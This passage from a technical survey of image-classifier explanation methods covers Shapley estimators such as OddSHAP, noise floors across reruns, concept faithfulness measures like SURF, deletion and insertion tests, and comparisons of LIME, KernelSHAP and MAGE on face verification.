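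This result explains two puzzles from the earlier examples. A score that is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible stays the same when the program swaps visible and hidden regions, so it is purely even and both Shapley values are zero. The two versions of the bicycle, where the classifier needs all three parts or any one of them, have the same odd part up to a constant shift of the score. In both versions, for any coalition with one or two parts visible, the bicycle contributes as much to the score as it does for the complement. KernelSHAP therefore gives the same values for both versions.

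When KernelSHAP samples each coalition of regions together with its complement, its regression separates into an odd problem and an even one, and the even part of the score no longer affects the estimated Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the estimates are exact if no more than two regions interact at a time. In that case, M − 1 suitable coalitions and their complements are enough for M regions. With 60 regions, this takes 118 runs of the classifier, plus one each for the blank and full pictures.

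They also proved that pairing never increases the variance in large samples, but the proof compares n pairs with n single coalitions, and the pairs need twice as many runs. With the same number of runs, pairing can give a higher variance, for example when a score is almost entirely odd and the complement adds little new information. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that pairing has no guaranteed advantage, though it did better on all the datasets they tested.

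### The odd estimator step by step

Interactions among three or more regions still cause errors, because KernelSHAP fits a linear formula. PolySHAP adds products of regions to that formula, but 60 regions have 34,220 triples, far too many to fit. The odd estimator, OddSHAP, keeps only some of the odd terms. It builds them from functions that equal 1 if an even number of the regions in a set T are visible and −1 if an odd number are. Such a function is odd exactly when T contains an odd number of regions, so OddSHAP can leave out pairs and other even groups.

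1. Draw coalitions in pairs and run the classifier on them.
2. Fit a large collection of small decision trees to the scores, and use it to find the odd sets T with the largest effects. By default, the program keeps about one coefficient, single regions included, for every ten coalitions.
3. Fit a coefficient β_T for each single region and each selected set, using KernelSHAP's weights and matching the blank and full pictures exactly.
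4. Calculate each value as φᵢ = −2 Σ β_T / |T|, summing over the fitted odd sets that contain region i.

In the bicycle example, each single part has a coefficient of −0.075, and so does the set of all three parts. The single-part term contributes 0.15 to a part's value, and this 0.15 is the part's Banzhaf value. The triple adds −2 × (−0.075)/3, or 0.05, for the correct total of 0.20.

Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo also starts from an approximation of the classifier. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit decision trees to the sampled scores and calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly. They then estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors and add the two sets of values, which works because Shapley values are additive. The better the trees fit, the smaller the errors left to estimate from samples.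 To avoid bias, they estimate this correction on coalitions that the trees were not fitted to. On eight tabular datasets, with 40 model runs per feature, the average relative squared error was 0.00014, compared with 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP and 0.00088 for KernelSHAP.

Fumagalli and colleagues included one image task in their comparison, a vision transformer with each photograph divided into 16 patches. This gives 65,536 coalitions, few enough to score them all and compute the exact values. Each method in the table used 1,705 coalitions. The third column converts the errors into the chance of putting two regions in the wrong order when their values differ by 0.02, assuming the errors are normal and independent. The last column gives each method's average rank over the tasks it could run (four tasks for PolySHAP and eight for the others).

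| Method | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁵) | Chance of a swap | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling random orders | 12 | 10% | 5.6 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 3.8 | 1.1% | 3.3 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 | 0.8% | 3.3 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | under 0.01% | 1.5 |
| Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo | 1.0 | under 0.01% | 2.6 |

The two newest approaches, OddSHAP and regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, are about equally accurate on images. OddSHAP is more accurate when there are more features. On one synthetic task with 60 features, its squared error was a sixth of that of regression-adjusted Monte Carlo. Both need a reasonable number of coalitions. With fewer than ten per region, OddSHAP just returns the Shapley values of its trees.

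A fixed experimental design that assumes no interactions among five or more features did very well on most tasks where the model was made of decision trees. On the vision transformer, its squared error was about 40 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions among that many features are active in the neural networks they tested, so an assumption that works on tabular data may fail on images.

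### The noise floor

Because reruns differ, a change in an explanation means little without knowing how much the explanation varies between reruns with nothing else changed. Patel calls this variation the seed-noise floor and measured it in the experiment with rounded ages. The classifier, a random forest, predicted from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel explained its predictions for 120 people, using 1,500 coalitions per explanation for KernelSHAP and 5,000 altered inputs for LIME. Each value in the table is the median change in age's importance after rounding, divided by the median change between two runs on the original data.

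| Ages rounded to | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 values, equal intervals | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 values, equal intervals | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 values, equal intervals | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 values, equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 values, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 values, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its floor in all six cases, but LIME's did in only two. Without the floor, someone could have reported all six LIME changes as effects of rounding. A ratio of change to floor below 1 shows that a person with two separate LIME runs could not tell the effect of rounding from chance. It does not prove that rounding had no effect, because Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding, which cancelled most of the noise in that comparison, while the floor compares different draws.

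Two common checks did not detect the changes. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after rounding was at least 0.979 in every case. The top three features typically stayed the same, even where KernelSHAP's value for age moved by 59 times the floor. LIME's median surrogate fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545. Rounding would not have affected a user who needed only a shortlist of features, but it would have changed the answer for anyone who wanted to know how much age mattered.

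Noise between reruns also limits how closely two methods can agree. In Patel's experiment, the median rank correlation between two reruns was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. If both methods estimated the same ranking, this noise would limit the correlation between them to roughly √(0.997 × 0.944), or 0.97. Only a lower correlation would suggest that they measure different things. The limit can be much lower for images, since reruns of LIME on scanned documents using Quickshift regions had an average rank correlation of only 0.43.

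### Stable explanations can be wrong

A method can be stable without reflecting what the classifier relies on. For example, a program that always names the centre of the picture gives the same answer on every run, whatever the classifier does. BayLIME with a very strong prior comes close to this, as does GLIME-Binomial when it samples only the intact photograph. Patel cites earlier work showing that improving stability does not necessarily improve accuracy, or the reverse. High agreement between runs therefore shows only that chance had little influence on the ranking, though low agreement is still a reason to distrust a single ranking.

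An unstable ranking is not always a defect. In the earlier example of the car, where either wheel is enough, both wheels have a Shapley value of 0.30. Their order is therefore random in every run, however many coalitions the program scores, and a rule that samples until the order is settled may never stop. The top-ranked region will differ in half of all pairs of runs, giving those pairs a Jaccard index of 0, even though a person looking at the highlighted regions would say "wheel" each time. Forcing the program to always rank the same wheel first would make the explanation more stable but less accurate.

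An analyst can usually distinguish a tie from a shortage of data by drawing more samples. If two regions differ in importance, they swap ranks less often as the standard errors shrink. Tied regions keep swapping while their values move closer together, and the analyst can report them as equally important.

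## What makes one concept set more faithful than another

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the classifier uses. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call an explanation completely faithful if someone could reproduce the classifier's output for every input from the explanation alone. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, say a faithful explanation identifies every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A short list of concepts cannot fully meet either standard, so researchers compare explanations to see which comes closer.

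### Properties that people mistake for faithfulness

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness alongside four properties that are easy to confuse with it. The study used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Two systems rated each concept in each photograph. One used MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and the other asked fixed questions of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures.

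The researchers divided each photograph into about seven superpixels and made 50 copies with different superpixels blacked out. They then fitted a surrogate made of decision trees to predict how far each rating would move. Their five measures are:

- Attribution accuracy: how well the regions with high importance match reference labels for the concept
- Fidelity: how well the surrogate predicts the changes in the rating, given as R²
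- Faithfulness: the correlation between how much of the concept's evidence is hidden and how far its rating moves
- Stability: the Jaccard index between the explanations of a photograph before and after someone stamps a date or logo on it
- Consistency: how little the importance values vary between reruns

Attribution accuracy is a measure of plausibility, which means agreement with what people consider the right evidence. Fidelity is another name for surrogate fit.

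Stability or surrogate fit was sometimes high when faithfulness was low. For lesions in one collection, the vision-language system's explanations had a Jaccard index of 1.00 after the researchers added a date, but the faithfulness correlation was only 0.18. For the optic disc in the same collection, the surrogate had an R² of 0.72 and the correlation was 0.17. A surrogate can accurately predict how black patches change a rating, even if the rating depends on the wrong patches.

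Poolpol and colleagues found a similar gap between plausibility and faithfulness. They trained a classifier to label breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free, and explained its answers with several kinds of heatmap. On a malignant scan, every method that explains one class at a time highlighted the lesion. But these methods differed in a deletion test on all 116 test scans, which measured the area under the curve (lower is better). Their scores ranged from 0.34 for the two best to 0.45 for GMAR, compared with 0.51 for deletion in random order. Grad-CAM was one of the two best, although its map of the malignant scan was the most diffuse.

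Completeness, in the sense that the values add up to the score, is easy to achieve, because even random positive numbers can be scaled to the right total. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness by design, but in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) they did poorly on a test of whether they identify the most influential pixels.

For the two retinal systems, the surrogate fitted the MedSAM ratings much better than the vision-language model's, with an average R² of 0.85 against 0.51. The vision-language model had more faithful explanations for blood vessels, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 across the four collections, compared with 0.14 to 0.51 for MedSAM. MedSAM had higher correlations for lesions and, in all four collections, for the optic disc. The vision-language model's lesion explanations changed less when a date appeared on the photograph.

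The vessel result may partly reflect the design of the test. Vessels extend over most of the retina, so hiding more of them also blacks out more of the photograph, which could change the rating by itself. For two of the collections, many of the vision-language model's attribution accuracies match surrogate-fit values elsewhere in the paper to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Neither system made a diagnosis, so the study tests whether a concept's rating depends on the part of the picture that contains it, but not whether a classifier relies on the concept.

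### Necessary regions and sufficient regions

Deletion and insertion tests work directly with the classifier's score. Suppose a method has ranked M regions, and let d₀, d₁, …, d_M be the scores after removing none of them, the top one, the top two and so on. Joining these points with straight lines gives

deletion area = (d₀/2 + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_{M−1} + d_M/2) / M

The insertion area uses the same formula with the scores obtained by revealing the regions in that order.

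In the four-region example, the three bicycle parts together add 0.60 to the score and the cycle path adds 0.18. KernelSHAP ranks the parts first, and large-bandwidth LIME ranks the path first. If the classifier needs all three parts to add the 0.60, removing regions in KernelSHAP's order takes the score from 0.78 to 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 and then 0. The deletion area is then (0.39 + 0.54)/4 = 0.2325. The table gives the results of four tests for both rankings.

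| Test | All three needed: parts first | All three needed: path first | Any one enough: parts first | Any one enough: path first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when the top region is removed | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Score when only the top region is visible | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.2325 | 0.2475 | 0.5325 | 0.5475 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.2475 | 0.2325 | 0.5475 | 0.5325 |

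When the classifier needs all three bicycle parts, removing the top region favours KernelSHAP's ranking and keeping only the top region favours LIME's. When any one part is enough, both results reverse. Removing a region tests whether it is necessary for the score, and showing it alone tests whether it is sufficient. Each part is necessary but not sufficient for the 0.60 score in the first case, and sufficient but not necessary in the second.

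Over the full curves, KernelSHAP's order is better by 0.015 every time. A formula in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) explains such margins. Each surplus, the extra score that a group of regions produces only when all of them are visible, counts from the step at which the last of them appears. When all three parts are needed, putting the path last instead of first makes the bicycle's 0.60 count for one more step and the path's 0.18 for three fewer. The gain is 0.60 − 3 × 0.18 = 0.06, or 0.015 after dividing by four.

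Neither order gives the best possible area. When all three parts are needed, removing one part and then the path gives a deletion area of 0.1425, far below the area for either ranking. When any one part is enough, revealing one part and then the path gives an insertion area of 0.6375. Hama and colleagues show more generally that ordering by Shapley value does not always give the best area, because the Shapley value averages a region's contribution over many contexts and the curve uses only one of them. The Shapley order is optimal if the score is a sum of separate effects, or an increasing function of such a sum, as in logistic regression.

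Sometimes no single ranking of regions can identify the best set of every size. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, point out that a ranking assumes the best set of n regions is always part of the best set of n + 1. In the version where all three parts are needed, the best single region to show is the path, which scores 0.18, but the best three are the bicycle parts, which score 0.60.

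The total area can also hide what happens in the first few steps, which matter most to someone who reads only the top concepts. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), a simple method that covers one patch at a time had steeper curves at first, but the paper's own method had the better total area in both tests. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) addresses this by also measuring the class probability when only the top 10% or 20% of the pixels remain.

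### Unnatural pictures and retraining

Critics object that the classifier's score may fall because deletion makes the image unnatural, not because it removes evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates the problem by including random masking in the comparison as if it were an explanation method. Isolated missing pixels lower the score by themselves, so part of the drop in any deletion curve is unrelated to the importance ranking.

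Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of removal method matters for their MRI classifier. The table gives deletion areas for a random order and for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with a transformer's attention weights, which control how much each patch uses information from the others. With attention masking, the transformer skips the removed patches, so they need no fill.

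| How patches are removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

A harsh fill such as black can hide the difference between a good ranking of patches and a random one. The best methods beat a random order by 0.18 with attention masking but by less than 0.01 with black fill, because the classifier's confidence collapses whichever patches turn black. Attention masking avoids this problem but works only for transformers. Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of methods also depends on how patches are removed. The evidence that the top two methods switch order is much weaker, because their confidence intervals overlap in every row.

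*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced another remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels of every image with a constant, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images containing the constant, a drop in accuracy should come from lost information.

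However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Suppose the original classifier needs all three parts of the bicycle. If the experimenter removes one part from every picture, a network retrained on the altered pictures can learn to recognize bicycles from the other two, so its accuracy may not fall even though the original needed the removed part. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not drop until all of them are gone. ROAR therefore measures how much information the data contain about the label, and the classifier under study may use only some of it.

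Hama and colleagues may have run into this problem when they applied ROAR to KernelSHAP and integrated gradients on two tabular datasets. The error rose in nearly a straight line as they removed features, so removing the supposedly important ones added about as much error as removing the rest. A control ranking that should have done clearly worse did nearly as well. Hama and colleagues could not tell whether both methods had failed or the remaining features had made up for the missing ones.

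ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Testing eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats requires 120 training runs, which is why *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* has no ROAR results for ImageNet.

The shape of the removed area can also give away the class. If an explanation always marks a bird's outline, the new network can recognize the bird from the shape of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces a test called ROAD, which makes the holes harder to detect by filling them with values that blend into the neighbouring pixels and adding a little noise. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurrier maps. This matters when comparing LIME with a pixel-level method, because LIME gives each region a single value, so its map is smooth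 inside each region. It matters less when both methods score the same regions.

### Fills, units and controls

A test can give a method an advantage by using the same fill as the method. Hama and colleagues show this with a network that predicts a physical quantity from measurements of particle collisions. They replaced each collision's measurements one at a time with those of a reference, and scored each method's ranking of the measurements by the area between the resulting curve and a straight line, where a larger area is better. Input × gradient multiplies each measurement by the network's gradient and, unlike KernelSHAP, does not use the reference. When the reference was a similar real collision, input × gradient had an insertion score of 7.6, compared with 18.5 for KernelSHAP. When the reference was the average collision, the scores were 21.6 and 23.5.

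This probably happened because the researchers had standardized the measurements, which makes every average zero. Multiplying the gradient by a measurement is then the same as multiplying it by that measurement's difference from its average across collisions. The test now used the reference built into input × gradient, but the method itself had not improved.

Using the same fill for the explanation and the test is reasonable if the question is about that fill, for instance how the classifier reacts when grey covers the wheel. It is a problem when the competing methods use different fills, or when someone claims that the result holds for removal in general. *MambaLIFT* (2026) specified mean-colour fill as its main test in advance, then repeated the evaluation with blur on the same explanations.

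Møller and colleagues tested their own method, Ra-NEM, with three fills (noise, a constant and blur). Ra-NEM trains a network to produce rankings with the best possible insertion and deletion areas. For one classifier, its insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.43, 0.47 and 0.26 with the three fills, respectively, compared with 0.27, 0.27 and 0.20 for RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues. Ra-NEM scored higher with all three, but on another classifier, VGG16, RISE beat it by 0.14 on the measure that Ra-NEM was trained to maximize. Ra-NEM's training used the same three kinds of fill, so these results do not show how it would do with a new one. A method trained on the test score also needs a different kind of test to confirm that its explanations are faithful.

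Insertion and deletion areas are not comparable if the methods score different regions. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains that even a perfect ranking does not reach an insertion area of 1 or a deletion area of 0, and that the best possible values depend on how many units there are and how many of them matter. If a fifth of the pixels matter and each adds the same amount, a perfect insertion curve rises in a straight line to 1 over the first fifth and stays there, giving an area of 0.90. If half the pixels matter, the area is 0.75.

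Merging the three bicycle parts into one region doubles the insertion area from 0.2475 to (0.60 + 0.39)/2, or 0.495, with the bicycle first and the path second, even though the classifier and the claim that the bicycle matters more than the path stay the same. The number of regions can also change how well the fill works. According to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), mean-colour fill hides less information when a picture is cut into more segments, because each segment is then more uniform in colour. A comparison is fairer if every pixel gets the value of its region, the same number of pixels is removed at each step for both methods, and the fill does not depend on the regions.

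A random order is the usual control, but it can mislead in both directions. When the classifier needs all three bicycle parts, random orders average 0.2025 on both deletion and insertion area. That is better than both KernelSHAP's and LIME's orders on deletion, but worse than both on insertion. If any one part is enough, both averages are 0.5775, so random orders look worse on deletion and better on insertion. Insertion minus deletion is a safer measure because it always averages zero for random orders. By that measure, KernelSHAP's order scores 0.015 in both versions of the example and LIME's scores −0.015.

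Beating a random order may also prove little. A much stricter control is to compare a heatmap with a version made without information about the class it is meant to explain, as Poolpol and colleagues did. For GMAR, the deletion area was 0.445 with the class and 0.444 without it, so GMAR apparently beat the random order by 0.07 only because it located parts of the scan that matter for every class. For Grad-CAM, removing the class information raised the area from 0.336 to 0.475, so most of its lead over the random order came from that information.

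### Tests with a known answer

An experimenter who already knows what the classifier uses does not need to infer it from a curve. The earlier examples of wolves in snow, written captions and red markers all follow this approach, with a cue planted in the training data. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes reference answers that follow from how the data was generated, which can test faithfulness, from those that come from human labels, which test plausibility.

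*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses images of filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. The backgrounds are unrelated to the class, so an explanation that highlights them is wrong, whereas in photographs of birds the water behind the bird may influence the prediction. But controlling the background does not fully establish which parts of a shape the network uses. A network could recognize a triangle from one corner, and an explanation that correctly marked only that corner would score worse than one that marked the whole triangle.

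*XAI-Units* (2025) makes this objection more generally. Many different models can fit the same data equally well, so knowing how the labels arose does not reveal which features a particular network learned to use. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same criticism of several earlier benchmarks. To avoid this problem, *XAI-Units* pairs its artificial data with hand-built models whose behaviour is known exactly. *AttributionLab* also uses networks with hand-set weights. In its experiments, the insertion and deletion tests ranked attribution methods in almost the same order as the known answer did. This is good evidence for the two tests in simple cases, but hand-built networks don't show how trained ones react to unnatural pictures.

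Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle which ranking is right. The four-region classifier was built by hand, and its score for all 16 coalitions is known. It uses all four regions, none of which is sky, so a test can reject an explanation that includes a patch of sky. But whether a bicycle part matters more than the path depends on whether we measure importance by removing a region, showing it alone, or averaging its effect over contexts. Tests with a known answer are therefore better at detecting missed or invented concepts than at judging the order of the real ones.

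### Surrogate Faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja avoid deletion. They study concepts in the second sense, as directions in a network's activations, and object that nobody knows how to delete such a concept cleanly. Setting its strength to zero may leave traces of it, affect other concepts, or produce activations that no real image would. In the earlier *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) found that concept-deletion scores depend on how the concept is deleted.

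Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, instead tries to recompute the network's output from the explanation. In the last layer of a typical classifier, the logit for class i is

yᵢ = fᵢ · h + bᵢ

where h is the image's activations, fᵢ the weights for the class and bᵢ a constant. In effect, the network measures the image along the direction of fᵢ and multiplies the result by the length of fᵢ. A concept-based explanation has the same ingredients, namely directions and importances, so SURF combines them in the same way:

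ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁cᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂cᵢ₂ + … + αᵢ_K cᵢ_K + bᵢ

Here cᵢₖ is the strength of the k-th concept for class i in the image, and αᵢₖ is the importance that the method assigned to that concept. The formula has no trainable parameters and is simple enough that a person could in principle calculate the sum by hand.

SURF then measures the error over all classes, once for logits and once for probabilities:

logit error = average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all images and classes

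probability error = average over images of ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the probability computed from ŷ. If the network gives "bicycle" 0.90 and the formula gives it 0.30, with the missing 0.60 spread over other classes, the probability error is 0.60. Measures that check only the predicted class would count this image as a success as long as "bicycle" still came first.

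To test the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations of a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 categories. The first, the perfect explanation, copies the directions and importances from the network's last layer. The second keeps the directions but draws the importances at random, and the third draws both at random. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation zero error and the other two more. The table compares SURF with the measures from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, using the probability error for all three.

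| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF passes. ICE's measure does not use the importances, so randomizing them does not change the score. ConceptSHAP's measure relies on the small trained network used in Yeh and colleagues' completeness score. With entirely random concepts, the network's predictions matched the classifier's 97.6% of the time, so meaningless concepts can look nearly complete. The network failed on the perfect explanation, with only 9% agreement, although a small network could give the right answer in that case. Training evidently did not find it, which is another reason to avoid measures that need training.

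Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, each with five concepts per class:

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

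A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active concepts at a time. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions instead of one. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* shows that the sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other networks, though the order of the other methods changed. When the task was to predict attributes of faces, MCD did best.

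Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They suggest that most do badly because they learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class. Concepts learned from cat images may not help explain why a photograph of a dog gets a low "cat" score, and a loss over all classes penalizes that failure. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as more concepts were added.

SURF's errors probably make some of the explanations look worse than they are, because SURF requires the importances to be on the right scale. In the check with random importances, the formula still agreed with the network's top class 97.5% of the time, yet the probability error was almost as large as for a completely random explanation. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which were not meant as weights for computing a logit, whereas Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances for MCD and HU-MCD from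 the classifier's own weights. CRAFT's probability error is close to that of a random explanation, but it identifies the top class 90.6% of the time, against 1.3% for the random one, so its concepts contain much more information than the probability error suggests. SURF is a strict test of the explanation's numbers, and someone who wants only a ranking of concepts should give more weight to other evidence.

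### From activations back to regions

SURF applies only to the last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations. Masking an image region affects the score through the whole network, so the same formula cannot test LIME or KernelSHAP. But both methods also produce a weighted sum, so an analyst can test them in a similar way by using that sum to predict the scores of masked images left out of the fit and measuring the error. If the program has fitted one sum per class, the analyst can do this for every class.

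The result then depends on the choice of masked images. When the bicycle classifier needs all three parts, the root-mean-square error over all 16 coalitions is 0.15 for large-bandwidth LIME and 0.27 for KernelSHAP. For the intact photograph, LIME's sum predicts 0.48 instead of 0.78, while KernelSHAP's is exactly right. Each method has the lower error on the images that its own regression emphasizes, much as a method scores better on a test that uses its own fill.

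The check with random explanations is easier to adapt. An analyst can shuffle the importance values among the regions many times and check whether the shuffled versions score worse than the original on average under the chosen test. For KernelSHAP's ranking of the bicycle regions, the deletion area alone fails this check when the classifier needs all three parts, and the insertion area alone fails it when any one part is enough. The difference between the two areas passes in both cases.

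## Direct comparisons of LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods

Doh and colleagues used LIME, KernelSHAP and MAGE to rank the same named parts of faces, then tested which method's top-ranked parts mattered most to the model. The task was verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, so the results may not apply to classifiers.

### Ranking the parts of a face

The study used two versions of FaceNet, a network that turns a photograph of a face into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers. One version was trained on the CASIA-WebFace collection and the other on VGGFace2. The system compares two faces by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which depends only on the angle between them as vectors.

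The researchers divided each face in three ways. The first division has 13 areas, with both eyes as one area. The second also has 13 but separates left from right, and the third has 30 smaller areas. Each method ranked the areas in every photograph, and a Borda count merged each method's rankings into one global ranking.

Doh and colleagues then hid the parts one after another, starting with the top-ranked. For 750 images, they measured how far the embedding moved. For 350 pairs, they hid parts of one face and measured how much the similarity score changed. If a ranking is good, hiding the first few parts should cause large changes. They tested on different images from those used to produce the rankings, to check that the rankings also worked on new faces.

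LIME's ranking did best for both networks and all three divisions. KernelSHAP was in the middle. MAGE started poorly but in some cases overtook KernelSHAP after a few parts. All three beat a random ranking at some point, but a ranking can do that and still be worse than random for the first few parts, which are the ones people read.

The test hid parts but never revealed them on a blank picture, so it measured which parts are necessary, not which are sufficient. It also favored rankings that put large parts first, since hiding a cheek changes more pixels than hiding an eyebrow. Ranking the parts by area alone would have been a useful second control.

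The global ranking also affects the explanations that users see. For a given pair of faces, the program hides each part, records the change in similarity and multiplies it by a weight based on the part's rank. With 30 parts, the weight is 30 for the top-ranked part and 1 for the last, so a ranking mistake can greatly change the explanation. In a survey of 61 people, 78% preferred these explanations to a LIME heatmap of superpixels and 12% preferred the heatmap. The survey shows how people responded to named parts and their presentation, but it didn't test which method is faithful.

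### How MAGE scores a part

Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, introduced MAGE to find concepts inside a network. It works with feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces:

1. Cut many images into square patches and run each patch through the network.
2. For every feature map in the last convolutional layer, record the position of the patch that activates it most in each image.
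3. Cluster the feature maps by these lists of positions, so that maps which usually respond at the same place form one group.

Each group is a candidate concept. In networks that distinguish cats from dogs, the researchers used 9 groups for VGG16 and 11 for ResNet-18. To see what a group responds to, the companion method Ms-IV switches off all other feature maps, hides one patch of an image and measures the effect.

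Ms-IV ranks a set of images by the classifier's output for a class, hides a patch in one image, ranks them again and measures the effect by how many places that image has moved. Doh and colleagues used parts of the face instead of patches and ranked the images by the length of their embeddings. They used one Borda count to combine the rankings from the different groups and another to combine images.

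The number of places an image moves depends on the other images as well as on the size of the change. Suppose a face has an embedding of length 9.8, and the other faces have lengths of 10.0, 9.9, 5.0 and lower. If hiding the eyes shortens the embedding to 5.1, the face keeps its place and the eyes score 0. If hiding the mouth lengthens it to 10.1, the face moves two places and the mouth scores 2. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues want their score to depend on how densely the images lie, but the test on faces measured distance, and by that measure the eyes matter far more than the mouth.

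Doh and colleagues attribute MAGE's slow start to its division of the network into groups. Different parts of the face may matter to different groups, so the program has to hide several parts before it affects the whole network.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues had earlier found that Ms-IV did better than LIME. In 512 pictures of cats and dogs, they hid the region that each method ranked most important. Hiding Ms-IV's region changed the class output more in about 70% of pictures. It changed the predicted class in 8% of pictures for both VGG16 and ResNet-18, compared with 3% and 6% for LIME. However, hiding LIME's region lowered the output slightly more often (83% against 80% for VGG16, and 70% against 65% for ResNet-18). Each method chose its own regions in that study. In the later comparison, where both had to use the same parts of the face, LIME did better, but the task and the score were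 also different.

### Did the choice of score help LIME?

LIME and KernelSHAP are both local methods, and their rankings became global only through the Borda count. Doh and colleagues call LIME and MAGE "global-aware" and KernelSHAP local. They argue that LIME takes context into account because its surrogate approximates a neighbourhood in embedding space. But KernelSHAP fits the same kind of surrogate to masked copies of a single photograph, so the distinction can't explain why LIME did better.

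A more plausible reason is that the two methods explained different scores. LIME and KernelSHAP can explain only one number at a time, and each embedding has 512. For LIME, the researchers used the embedding's 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They do not state which number they used for KernelSHAP.

The 1-norm is related to the distance in the first test. If e is the original embedding and e′ the embedding with a part hidden, then

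| ‖e‖₁ − ‖e′‖₁ | ≤ √512 · ‖e − e′‖₂

The right-hand side is about 22.6 times the distance that the test measured, so a part that changes the norm a lot must also move the embedding. However, a part can move the embedding without changing the norm. In an embedding with only two entries, for example, a change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) moves the embedding by 1.41 but leaves the norm at 7.

The link is weaker in the test on pairs because cosine similarity ignores length. Halving every entry of an embedding halves its norm but does not change its similarity to any other face. LIME still did best on that test, so its success there did not follow automatically from its score. Explaining a norm is not enough to do best either, since MAGE's ranking also used one (the 2-norm, or ordinary length).

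MAGE may also have sorted the faces by rounding errors. The original FaceNet scales every embedding to a length of 1, and if the networks in this study did the same, the lengths MAGE sorted by would differ only because of rounding. That alone could explain its poor start. LIME's 1-norm would still vary, but it would only show whether a few entries dominate the embedding.

The study is good evidence that LIME, as the researchers ran it, found parts that these networks rely on. It does not show that LIME would beat KernelSHAP if both explained the same quantity. The natural quantity to explain would be the similarity of the pair, since that is the system's actual output.

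### Segment Anything and Shapley values

In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared methods on ordinary image classification. Their method, EAC, uses Segment Anything to outline the objects in a picture and then estimates each object's Shapley value. Running the ResNet-50 classifier on every sampled coalition of objects took more than 24 hours per image.

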